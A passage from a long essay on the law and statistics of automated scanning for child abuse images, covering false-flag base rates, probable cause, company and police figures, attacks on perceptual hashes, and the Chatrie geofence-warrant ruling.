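Police investigate people, and a scanner that is nearly always right about pictures can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Continue the invented example with the better software. The 10 billion images belong to 2 million users with 5,000 images each, and 1,000 of those users hold all the illegal images, 1,000 apiece. If mistakes fall at random, the chance that an innocent user gets at least one false flag is

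1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%.

The software therefore flags roughly 10,000 innocent users along with the 1,000 guilty ones. About 99% of the flagged images are illegal, but only about 9% of the flagged users have any illegal images. A typical guilty user has 900 correct flags, while almost every flagged innocent user has one false flag.

With the worse software, an innocent user gets five false flags on average, and more than 99% of innocent users get at least one. A flag on an account would therefore be almost no evidence against its user.

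If the provider using the better software waited for a second flag before reporting anyone, the number of innocent users it reported would fall from about 10,000 to about 25. Apple planned a threshold of this kind for its abandoned matching system. The improvement is smaller if false flags come in groups. A father who takes 20 nearly identical photographs of his son in the bath may get 20 false flags, and an application that cites them all will look much stronger than it is. A judge should ask how many flags an account has and whether the flagged pictures are independent of one another.

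A rule that reports users only after a second flag would miss almost all guilty users if each held only one illegal image. A provider has to choose between missing guilty users and reporting innocent ones, and its choice affects how much suspicion a report should create.

### Statistics about other people

Even if a judge knew all these numbers, the evidence might still be of the wrong kind. In *Hassle*, Bambauer (2015) imagines an officer who applies for warrants to search every student room at Harvard College for drugs, relying on a sound study that found illegal drugs in 60% of the rooms. A judge would certainly refuse, although probable cause is usually thought to require a probability below 60%. The textbook explanation is that the study describes Harvard students in general and gives no reason to suspect a particular one. Courts have long rejected purely statistical evidence of this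 sort, even under standards lower than probable cause.

A hash match is much more individualised than the Harvard study, because the software examined this user's file and matched it to a particular illegal image. A classifier's score is less individualised than a hash match, because the software examines the user's file but scores the picture by its resemblance to other people's pictures. A program that scored accounts by the owner's age, location and hours of activity would be close to the Harvard study, because it would base suspicion on what the owner has in common with strangers.

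The U.S. Supreme Court faced a simpler version of the problem in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy checked a truck's number plate, learned that its owner had a revoked licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court held that the deputy could reasonably assume the owner was at the wheel. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, objected that a generalisation about drivers had replaced the officer's own grounds for suspicion.

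The scholar Richard Re argued that the problem with this stop was that it lacked individualisation more than suspicion. Orin Kerr disagreed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What is "individualized" suspicion?*, calling the stop quite individualised. Kerr's view is persuasive for hash matches, where the software has matched this particular file. It is less helpful for a classifier, which measures only how much the file resembles others.

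Andrew Ferguson (2012) concluded in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* that forecasts of crime would significantly affect how courts assess reasonable suspicion under existing law. In a later article, whose abstract Blackman (2014) reproduced in *big data and predictive reasonable suspicion*, Ferguson traces the difficulty to the kind of case that shaped the doctrine. An officer typically sees a stranger do something odd in the street and knows very little else about him. Ferguson calls this "small data". Large databases let police find a suspect through the records he leaves behind, without anyone having watched him. A CyberTip often starts an investigation this way, and it gives the officer a name or an address along with the suspicion.

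Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, considered programs that apply machine learning to government data to identify people who are probably committing crimes. With an ordinary database, an officer decides whether the facts are suspicious, but these "automated suspicion algorithms" make that decision too, which only people had done before. Rich argued that a prediction should not be enough by itself for probable cause, because the law requires a judgement on all the circumstances and a program uses only the data it has.

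A content classifier has the same limitation, since it assesses a photograph without information about whether the recipient is a paediatrician. An officer can find out who the recipient is before applying for a warrant, and the judge can weigh that fact alongside the score. Under Rich's approach, the score could still count, which seems right because an imperfect clue can be valuable when other evidence supports it.

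### The burden on innocent people

Bambauer thinks the usual distinction between individual and statistical evidence is mistaken, because all suspicion rests on probabilities. A police officer who follows a weaving car, for example, relies on a rough belief about how many drivers of weaving cars are drunk. Bambauer proposes that courts measure the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find evidence, and the hassle rate, which is the chance that an innocent person in the relevant population will be searched or stopped.

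The Harvard warrants have an acceptable hit rate, but they would subject about 2,400 of 6,000 students to a search that found nothing. A detective who relies on tips and observation cannot search that many people, even if he is often wrong. Bambauer argues that requiring individualised suspicion has protected the public mainly by confining police to slow and expensive methods. Because cheap software removes that protection, she thinks courts should directly limit hassle, the chance that an innocent person is searched.

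By her measures, the better software in the invented example has a hit rate of 99% if courts count pictures, but only 9% if they count users. If the police search every user it flags, the hassle rate is about 0.5%, or 10,000 innocent people among 2 million. If the scan itself counts as a search, every innocent user is searched and the hassle rate is 100%, however accurate the software is.

Bambauer suggests that police could keep hassle low by choosing at random among the people a reliable program identifies. Her example is software that detects drug sales on security cameras. Random selection is fairer than letting officers pick, but it is poorly suited to child abuse cases, because ignoring a reliable flag might leave a child with an abuser. Lowering f, or requiring more evidence before a search, is a better way to reduce the burden there.

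Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, is more optimistic than Rich. He argues that predictive algorithms can assess reasonable suspicion and probable cause far more accurately than people do, so police would stop and search fewer innocent people. He accepts that courts must first ensure that the programs do not rely on improper factors such as race, and must deal with the requirement of individualised suspicion.

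Evidence of what officers have found suspicious gives this argument some support. Bambauer cites an expert report on more than 2 million stops by New York police between 2004 and 2009, in which officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason 42% of the time. She also quotes Justice Marshall's list of behaviour that agents had found suspicious at airports, which includes leaving the plane first, leaving it last, acting nervous and acting too calm. A program with a known error rate would be easier to check than officers who can find almost anything suspicious.

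But the comparison favours software only if both assess the same people. An officer who misjudges furtive movements can stop a few dozen people in a week, whereas a provider can apply a faulty scan to every account. Simmons's promise that police will search fewer innocent people holds if software replaces the officer's guesses about people he would have stopped anyway. Scanning everyone creates new suspects, so the number of innocent people searched can rise even if each flag is more reliable than an officer's hunch.

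### Explanations and numbers

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, argued in his 2017 article *Plausible Cause* that a judge must have an explanation as well as a probability. Police should be able to say why the facts suggest wrongdoing, so that the judge can examine their reasoning. In the past, courts did not have to separate the two, because an officer who could show that a crime was likely could usually also explain why. Machine learning, however, can produce a good prediction that nobody can explain.

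The strongest support for treating an unexplained flag as probable cause is Florida v. Harris, in which the Supreme Court relied on evidence that Aldo, a drug-detection dog, was usually right. Still, the judge in a drug-dog case knows why an alert matters, because drugs have a smell and the dog has learned to recognise it. A hash match is just as easy to explain, because the file matches one a reviewer has already classified as illegal. When a classifier flags a picture, the officer may be able to say only that the model gave it a score of, say, 0.93.

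An explanation also lets the judge notice when the software flagged a message for an irrelevant reason. If the officer can say that a grooming classifier reacted to a request for secrecy, the judge can consider whether the request might have come from an aunt planning a surprise party, which a score alone would not allow. Brennan-Marquez's requirement is therefore more useful for classifiers than for exact matches, where the main question is whether the list is right.

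In a 2012 essay, Kerr raised a different objection to relying on numbers. He argued that courts should not fix a percentage for probable cause, because police choose what a judge sees, and a fixed number would encourage the judge to do the sum and stop wondering what is missing. The Harvard example was originally his, and his version concerned one named student's room rather than all of them. A judge who reads that application will wonder why the officer chose that student. The officer may have had an improper motive, or may have already tried other ways of finding evidence and failed, but neither fact would appear in the application.

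The same could happen with flags. In an application, an officer might report a score of 0.93 and leave out that an older version of the model had scored the picture at 0.20, or that a reviewer had been unsure about the child's age. If the legal standard were 50%, the officer could present the high score as sufficient on its own.

With a fixed percentage, judges would have to treat similar cases alike, and software companies would know how accurate their systems must be. But a judge can use error rates without adopting a fixed threshold, just as *Harris* allowed judges to consider a dog's test results without a checklist. A judge who refuses to set a number still needs to know whether 8% or 99% of similar flags are right, so Kerr's argument should not become an excuse for ignoring statistics.

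### What officers tell the judge

The application in *Maher* shows how a judge can approve a warrant without knowing a machine's role in it. NCMEC had forwarded the file to the New York State Police as "Apparent Child Pornography (Unconfirmed)". In July 2020, investigator Laura Croneiser applied for a warrant to search two email accounts. She wrote that Google had reported an image of child pornography, but did not mention that the report rested only on a computer match. She could also describe the picture because she had opened the file.

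The 2026 appeals rulings give officers some idea of what to include in a warrant application. The court in *Brillhart* relied on the kind of testimony about hashing that was missing in *Lowers*. Google's reports on Brillhart also carried standard industry categories, such as B1 for a sex act involving a child who has reached puberty. Both cases involved warrantless searches, but an officer applying for a warrant could likewise state what kind of matching the company used, whether a trained person had classified the original image, and in which category.

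Stephen Johnson's case came closer to testing machine output alone, because the magistrate judge found probable cause in an application that relied on Google's reports and left out what Detective Sullivan had seen. Each partial match was weaker evidence than an exact one, but there were 19 reports about files in the same account, and they were unlikely to all be wrong unless the same kind of error had affected them all.

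These applications concerned matches to images that someone had already identified as illegal. A classifier's flag on a new picture would need more support. The officer should state how often the model wrongly flags legal pictures at the score threshold the company uses, with figures from ordinary users' files rather than from a test set in which half the images show abuse. If 92% of such flags were wrong, the officer would need other evidence about the account before a judge could reasonably sign the warrant.

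Where the figures are good enough, the judge could still limit the first warrant to opening the flagged file, and require a new application before officers search the rest of the account or the user's home. If a reliable system then made one of its rare mistakes, an officer would see a family photograph and close the case without searching the house. Each step would need probable cause, so a weak flag would not justify even the first warrant.

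## How often flags are right and what they lead to

Published figures for how often a scanner's flags are right range from more than 99% to about 20%, but they measure different things. Software can match the wrong picture, or correctly match a legal picture that should never have been on the list. A report about a plainly illegal image may also be useless to the police because it doesn't lead to anyone they can find.

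### What the companies counted

Companies that scan messages under the EU's temporary permission must publish yearly figures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the 2023 and 2024 figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers. The companies calculated their error rates in different ways, and none gave a full breakdown by technology.

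Google's figures are the easiest to interpret. In 2024 its hash-matching flagged 1,834 items, and human reviewers rejected 10 of them, or 0.54%. In 2023 they rejected 18 of 1,576, or 1.14%. The reviewers therefore judged about 99% of the flags to be right. These figures don't show how much illegal material the software missed, or whether the police would have agreed with the reviewers.

Meta calculated its error rate by dividing the number of items it restored after appeals by the number it had acted on. In 2024 it restored 1,800 out of 1.5 million items, or 0.12%. This method counts only the mistakes that users successfully appealed, so a wrong flag is counted as correct if the user was too ashamed to appeal. Users appealed over about 76,900 items that year, and Meta restored roughly 2% of those. LinkedIn also relied on appeals, and reported an error rate of 0% for 2023, when nobody appealed.

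Microsoft had too little data to calculate an error rate, but it reported a figure that may be more useful to a judge. It checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or roughly one in 370,000, compared with one in 10,000 for the invented provider in the earlier example. If illegal files are as rare as Microsoft's count suggests, more than a quarter of flags will be wrong even when the software wrongly flags only one legal item in a million. The true share of illegal files may be higher, since Microsoft could count only what it found.

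### Known images, new images and conversations

Matching known images is by far the most accurate kind of scan. The European Commission repeats the error rate of one in 50 billion that Newsom cited for PhotoDNA, and attributes it to 2019 testimony to the U.S. Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the program. That estimate is compatible with error rates like Google's, because Google counted mistakes only among the files its software had flagged, and the software flags hardly any legal files.

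For new images, the European Commission relies on what Thorn, an American non-profit, says about the detection software it makes. Thorn says its classifier can reach 99% precision, which means that 99 of every 100 flags are right. The Commission equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one wrong flag for every 1,000 legal images checked. The two figures agree only if about one in ten of the images checked is illegal. If illegal images were as rare as in Microsoft's data, well over 99% of the flags from a classifier with that false-positive rate would be wrong.

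Yubo supplied the only rates from real use for detecting grooming and new images. Its moderators read the conversations its software flagged and took no action in 20% of cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Yubo's users are young and strangers often approach them. Grooming would be rarer on a service that people mostly use to talk to their relatives, so a larger share of the same software's flags would be wrong there.

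The European Commission also cites research in which programs reached 92% accuracy in detecting grooming, meaning that 92% of all their predictions were correct. Where grooming is rare, a program that never flagged anything would score higher.

### Deliberate attacks on perceptual hashes

All these figures cover accidental errors, but someone trying to fool a perceptual hash can cause far more errors. Programmers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software in August 2021, and within days others had made unrelated images with the same hash. Lukas Struppek and colleagues showed in 2022 that slight changes to a picture could also make NeuralHash miss it.

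In the same year, Shubham Jain and two colleagues at Imperial College London altered images so that several perceptual hashing algorithms no longer matched them to the originals. This worked for more than 99.9% of the images, which still looked much the same to a person. A provider could loosen the matching threshold to catch such copies, but it would then flag many more innocent pictures.

In 2023, Jonathan Prokos and colleagues caused both misses and false matches in PhotoDNA and in PDQ, Meta's matching program. In 2024, Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium caused false matches in widely used systems without relying on knowledge of their inner workings.

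Evasion is a more practical danger than incriminating somebody else, because an offender can alter his own files. To incriminate somebody else, an attacker needs the hash of a listed image, and has to doctor a picture to match it and get that picture into the victim's account. An employee who opened the picture would usually see that it was harmless, but Google does not always have somebody look at it.

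### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the parents took some on the father's phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after the photographs were taken, Google disabled the account, and the father lost his email, his contacts, years of family pictures and his phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

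Google also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his data, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, so Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

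The photographs were new, so hash-matching could not have flagged them. A classifier did, and a Google employee who knew nothing about the doctor confirmed the flag. If Google measured its classifier the way it measures its hash-matching, Mark's pictures would count as a correct flag.

Hill found a second father, in Texas, whose story was almost the same. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate from, and the figures on appeals are only slightly more useful. The European Commission reports that in the EU in 2024, 216 people asked Google to reverse a suspension and 19 got their accounts back. Google did not explain why it accepted those appeals or rejected the others.

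### What the police made of the reports

German police figures look much worse than Google's. NCMEC sent the federal criminal police (BKA) 205,728 tips in 2024. Only 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 48% were not, according to a joint press release from the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). For 2023, Germany's parliament reports that 89,336 of 180,287 tips were relevant, so slightly more than half were not (Bundestag, 2025).

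Google's reviewers and the German police can both be right, because the reviewers checked whether a file met an American definition of CSAM and the police asked whether somebody had committed a crime in Germany. German law, for example, exempts some sexual images that teenagers make with each other's consent and keep for personal use. The tips also come from many companies and include public posts as well as private messages. The German total therefore does not measure how often scanning software matched the wrong picture.

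Critics nevertheless call the irrelevant half false reports. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the journalist Meister (2026) quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left Party member of parliament, as saying that these reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. "False" is misleading if it suggests a technical error, but the fact that the software worked as intended makes little difference to a sixteen-year-old when a company employee and a police officer have looked at their lawful picture.

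Irish figures separate the categories better. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published police data on 4,192 NCMEC referrals from 2020. The police confirmed 852, or 20%, as abuse material and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives. The other 2,869, or 68%, were in neither group. The council objected that the police had kept data on people they had cleared.

Critics often add that the Swiss federal police consider about 80% of machine-generated reports irrelevant to criminal law. That figure is usually quoted without a breakdown of the reasons, so it has the same weakness as the German one.

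Police can also miss a mistake or make their own. In 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography. The material was two legal YouTube videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after a journalist asked (Meister, 2026, *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*). The case did not involve scanning private messages, but it is a reason not to assume that an officer has looked at everything the police send out.

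Even a correct report may identify a child as the suspect. In 2025 the German police recorded 34,819 suspects in cases of child abuse images, of whom 7,481 were under 14 and 7,680 were adolescents, according to UBSKM's *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026). Minors made up 44% of the suspects. Many had filmed themselves or forwarded a picture without thinking. The statistics do not separate cases that began with a scan, so they cannot show whether scanning picks up more minors than other methods.

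### Convictions and identified children

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The total had fallen from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, reports NCMEC's warning that this did not mean less harm. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling reports about the same viral content. If 5,000 people forward one shocking video, the number of reports now depends partly on how NCMEC and the companies group those incidents.

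EU countries have to count the children identified and the offenders convicted through voluntary scanning, but few can do so. Their returns add up to 22,473 identified children in 2024. Germany reported 19,344 of them, but its figure covers every child abuse investigation, including those unconnected to the internet. The total is therefore a very poor measure of how many children were identified through scanning.

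A few countries gave narrower figures. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found 6 in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. Sweden counted 14 convictions linked to NCMEC reports that year, down from 123 in 2022 and 95 in 2023. Estonia counted 4 in 2024. Denmark opened 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports. These numbers understate the eventual results, because an investigation can take years and one report may help identify a child in another country.

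Romania's return helps to explain why so many reports lead to the identification of so few children. Romania had identified no Romanian victims, which it attributed to most of the material being already known internationally. Police may already have found the child in a picture that has circulated for years. New photographs are more likely to lead police to children they have not yet found, but only classifiers can detect new photographs, and they are less accurate than tools that match known images.

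British figures are far higher. The Home Office said in 2023 that information from social media companies led every month to about 800 arrests and the safeguarding of up to 1,200 children. This is among the strongest evidence for supporters of scanning, because it connects company reports to results. But the figures do not separate scanning from reports by users, and "safeguarding" can cover anything from removing a child from an abuser to arranging support for a family.

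The European Commission concluded that it could not calculate the number of children that scanning had helped to identify, but inferred that this number was significant. The civil-liberties network EDRi (2024) had objected to nearly the same sentence in the previous edition of the Commission's report, saying that the data did not support it. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, argues that 708,894 reports in a year are "noise" for the police when the number of resulting convictions is unknown.

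Both readings go beyond the data. The Swedish, Estonian and Austrian figures are small, but they show that some reports lead to convictions and to children being identified. They do not support a claim that scanning identifies thousands of children a year in the EU.

The European Commission wrote that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer on proportionality, but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". Companies and governments had supplied so little that it is hard to see what would have counted as an indication. The companies had not even said whether they were scanning in the least intrusive way. The Commission also rejected any numerical standard based on children rescued, because of the damage that abuse does to each child. That is a fair reason not to use such a standard, but assessing proportionality still requires asking whether a narrower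 measure would have found the same children.

### Too many reports to investigate

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces for an April 2024 study of the CyberTipline. Most thought the system enormously valuable, but officers said they could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports may look identical, each with one image and one account name, even though one leads to a man who is abusing his daughter and the other to somebody who forwarded a tasteless meme. Estimates of the share of American reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%.

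The researchers partly blame the companies. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offence, and some did not indicate whether an employee had viewed the file, which can force an officer to get a warrant before opening it. Low-paid analysts and outdated software at NCMEC also made it harder to sort the reports. Many reports never received a proper investigation, so the low arrest rate does not show that the other 92% to 95% were wrong.

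Swedish police had also set aside NCMEC reports, some dating from 2018, and in 2023 they ran a national operation to clear them.

Since the Stanford study, bundling has cut the number of duplicates, and the longer preservation period has given police more time. NCMEC has also issued guidelines on the new reporting duties, but those duties add to the workload. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) says NCMEC attributes much of the increase in enticement and trafficking reports in early 2025 to the wider duty to report. Grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.

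Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. An investigator who receives an image in one of these reports may have to establish whether the child in it is real before looking for her. Nobody has published a new arrest rate that would show whether the changes since 2024 have made the average report more useful.

### When legal permission lapsed

EU law has twice stopped permitting companies to scan private messages, which offers a rare chance to see what happens without scanning. When permission first lapsed in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until a temporary law restored permission in July 2021.

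The fall in reports is good evidence that scanning by one very large company produced a large share of them. Child-protection organisations treat the fall as a measure of abuse that went unseen, but it cannot show how many offenders or children the police missed, because nobody tracked what the missing reports would have led to. In Germany, however, tips from NCMEC rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 78,601 in 2021, although companies lacked legal cover for scanning for more than half of that year. Tips about public posts, or a surge after scanning resumed, could account for the rise.

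Permission to scan private messages lapsed again on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against another extension. On 23 July the EU restored it until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The new permission does not cover encrypted messaging services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

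The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in tips. In late June it was still receiving more than 500 a day, compared with an average of 562 in 2024. It told Meister that the numbers had dipped slightly but regularly fluctuated, and that it could not establish a concrete link between the dip and the end of the law.

Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning, relying on their terms of service or on other EU legislation. The lapse removed their clearest legal basis without stopping most of the scanning, so it cannot show what would happen if the companies obeyed a ban on scanning. The 2020 interruption is a better test because Facebook stopped scanning.

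Encryption has provided a third test. Between 2023 and 2024, reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell by 59%, from 831,700 to 344,200. NCMEC attributes part of its overall decline to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. Bundling began at around the same time, so not all of the fall represents lost information. The fall also does not show that abuse declined. None of the three episodes has produced a reliable count of the children police failed to find.

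### Investigations that begin with suspicion

Police can also start an investigation from a forum, a complaint or a known offender. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a hidden website for sharing abuse images, and investigated its visitors. By 2017 the investigation had led to at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad. The FBI said investigators had identified or rescued 55 American children and 296 in other countries.

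In 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the results of an investigation led by the Bavarian police into Kidflix, a streaming platform for abuse videos. The platform had about 1.8 million users. Investigators identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 of them and protected 39 children.

These results are impressive compared with Austria's 6 children from 18,276 reports, but the comparison is skewed in favour of the forum investigations because agencies publicise their most successful operations and nobody publishes the staff hours behind a typical one. Fewer than one in 1,000 Kidflix users became an identified suspect. These investigations also find people who gather on a dedicated site, and may miss a man who trades pictures with one friend by email.

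User reports are another alternative, and they work even when a provider cannot read messages. Czechia's 22,580 reports in 2024 included 620 from WhatsApp. Since WhatsApp's servers cannot scan encrypted messages, those 620 must have come from what the company can still see, such as profile pictures and messages that a recipient has reported. But a child who trusts her abuser is unlikely to report him, and two men who exchange images willingly will not report each other.

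Germany's police and public hotlines recorded 49,231 tips about abuse images online in 2025, up from 31,536 the year before, according to the Bundestag's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026). Far more tips came from NCMEC, but the German figure covers the internet in general, so it does not measure what people report from private chats.

The two approaches also overlap. Europol said most suspects identified in the Kidflix case were already in its databases. Supporters of scanning can point out that company reports help fill such databases. Critics can answer that if police already had information about these men, they were short of investigators rather than flags.

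## Warrants that cover many people at once

Critics of scanning usually propose warrants instead, because a judge checks the grounds before officers read anyone's messages. This is straightforward when the police have a suspect. When they know of a crime but have no suspect, they may ask a judge to order a company to search its records. The search looks for everyone who was near the scene, typed a certain phrase or used a certain service, and most of the people it finds are innocent.

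American law does not require officers to suspect the person whose property they search. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers, although nobody at the paper was a suspect. The police needed to show only that the photographs were probably there.

In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), which the Court later distinguished in *Pringle*, police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender frisked a customer, Ventura Ybarra, and found heroin in his cigarette packet. The Court held that police do not have probable cause to search someone merely because that person is near a suspect.

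A company's database holds many people's records in one place, so a court can treat it like the newspaper office or like the bar. If it is like the office, the police need only a good reason to think the database contains evidence, but if it is like the bar, they need a reason to search each customer's records.

### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. He then drew a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police did not know his name.

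On 14 June the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones inside a boundary drawn on a map. The boundary was a circle around the credit union with a radius of 150 metres. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on, logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court.

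Google and the police narrowed the data in three steps:

| Step | What Google produced | Period covered | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle, without names | 4.20 to 5.20 pm | 19 |
| 2 | Positions inside and outside the circle, without names | 3.50 to 5.50 pm | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area right after it. He pleaded guilty and appealed over the use of the location data.

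### Data that a company holds

The government argued that the police had not searched anything, because Chatrie had given his location to Google. This argument relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1976 to a customer's bank records and in 1979 to the numbers a subscriber dialled on a landline.

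The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records give an intimate picture of a person's life, and that people who carry a phone do not share their location in the ordinary sense. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period, or for every phone in an area, would also be a search.

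In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them. When the government pointed out that the police had obtained only two hours of data, Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a private home, and that officers who can pick any two hours from a complete record have great power over everyone in it. The government conceded that following someone into a home would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. The Court replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds.

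The government also argued that users had to switch Location History on, and that only about a third of account holders had done so. Kagan thought that figure was too low, and noted that Google repeatedly urged people to use the service without explaining how closely it would track them. More importantly, almost everything people do on a phone requires a similar choice, including sending an email or uploading a picture to Google Photos. In her view, users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

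That reasoning weakens the view of the concurring judge in Stephen Johnson's case that stored files deserve less protection than location records because users choose to store them. But *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had demanded, so it does not stop Google from finding a file through its own scan and reporting it. It also does not defeat the argument that a scan for contraband is not a search, because *Caballes* depends on what a technique can reveal rather than what it reveals in a particular case.

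Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the reasonable-expectations test, which he considers too vague to apply. He treated the location data as Chatrie's property, because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it. On this view, giving the data to Google for certain purposes did not end Chatrie's rights in it, just as handing car keys to a valet does not end a driver's ownership of the car.

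Gorsuch also placed the start of the search earlier than Kagan did. She referred to the moment when the police gained access to the data, while he held that the government was already searching when it made Google look through Chatrie's records at step one. On his approach, if a law forced providers to scan every account, the government would be searching all of them, even if the police never saw anything from most. Kagan's opinion leaves open whether such scanning would be a search of every account.

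### The dissent

Justice Alito objected first that the Court should never have taken the case. Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants. He also thought the ruling could not help Chatrie, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. Justice Barrett thought the Court was right to take the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in records of where he went in public, since he had chosen to let Google have them.

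Alito would have confined *Carpenter* to long, comprehensive records that users cannot avoid creating. He asked how courts could now distinguish phone locations from bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches, which can be just as revealing. This is his best point, because the majority did not overrule the bank-records case and gave lower courts no clear test for when it still applies.

The uncertainty matters less for private messages and stored photographs, because Kagan's argument for protecting location data was partly that it resembles them.

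### Probable cause for whom?

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It told the Fourth Circuit to consider probable cause and particularity at each of the three steps. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the trial judge had found the warrant unconstitutional because the police had no particularised probable cause to search all 19 users.

Suppose the robber's phone was among the 19 and nothing yet distinguished them. The chance that a given user was the robber was 1 in 19, or about 5%. If he was still among the nine users at step two, the chance was about 11% before the police looked at the new data. If he was among the final three and each was equally likely to be him, it was a third. No judge would let the police search one of the 19 people's homes on a 5% chance.

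The government defined the question differently, arguing that there was probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime. By this reasoning, the database was like the newspaper office in *Zurcher*. The robber had apparently been using a phone, and data about other people might lead to a witness or an accomplice. The argument's weakness is that it would justify searching almost any large database after almost any crime, so the limits on the search would have to come mainly from the particularity requirement.

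In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) argued that a geofence warrant can be particular enough if it is narrow in time and space. He thought the warrant in this case was narrow enough at step one, but that its validity at step two was unclear. He had also written on The Volokh Conspiracy that warrants for such records should be able to reach much further than the trial judge allowed.

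Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, and gave no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The data for three of the nine users at step two showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson objected that the officers never had to persuade a judge that they needed this additional information.

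Her objection fits the history of general warrants well, because the complaint in Dryden Leach's case was that the messengers had chosen whom to arrest. At step one the circle and the hour determined whose data the police received, but at the later steps the officers were free to choose which phones to pursue. They could have returned to the magistrate with the anonymous data and a reason for selecting each phone. This would have added little delay, since the case was already almost four weeks old when the police applied for the warrant.

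Other critics think more steps would not be enough. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2026) argued that the three-step method did not fix the warrant's lack of particularity. The NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, considers all geofence warrants general warrants because they name no suspect and involve searching the data of millions of people.

The Fifth Circuit had accepted this view in *United States v. Smith* (2024). Postal inspectors were investigating the 2018 robbery of a mail driver in Mississippi. To find the phones near the scene, Google had to search the records of 592 million accounts. The court held that the Fourth Amendment prohibits geofence warrants altogether, because they never specify a user whose data the police want. It still upheld the convictions because the inspectors had acted in good faith.

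The Fifth Circuit is right that the search in *Smith* was enormous if every account is searched when a computer scans it. But on Kerr's long-standing view, a search occurs only when a person sees the data, and the police in *Smith* received data on very few people. The same disagreement would decide whether a law could require providers to compare all their users' files with a list. In the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, such a law would be very hard to defend unless hash-matching is exempt as a test for contraband.

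EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered* lists an early 2025 decision in which a court applied the reasoning of the geofence rulings beyond Google's data. The court relied on those rulings to refuse warrants for tower dumps, which are records of all the phones that connected to a mast. EDRM also lists a Texas decision that upheld a narrow geofence warrant in a murder case.

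### Back in the Fourth Circuit

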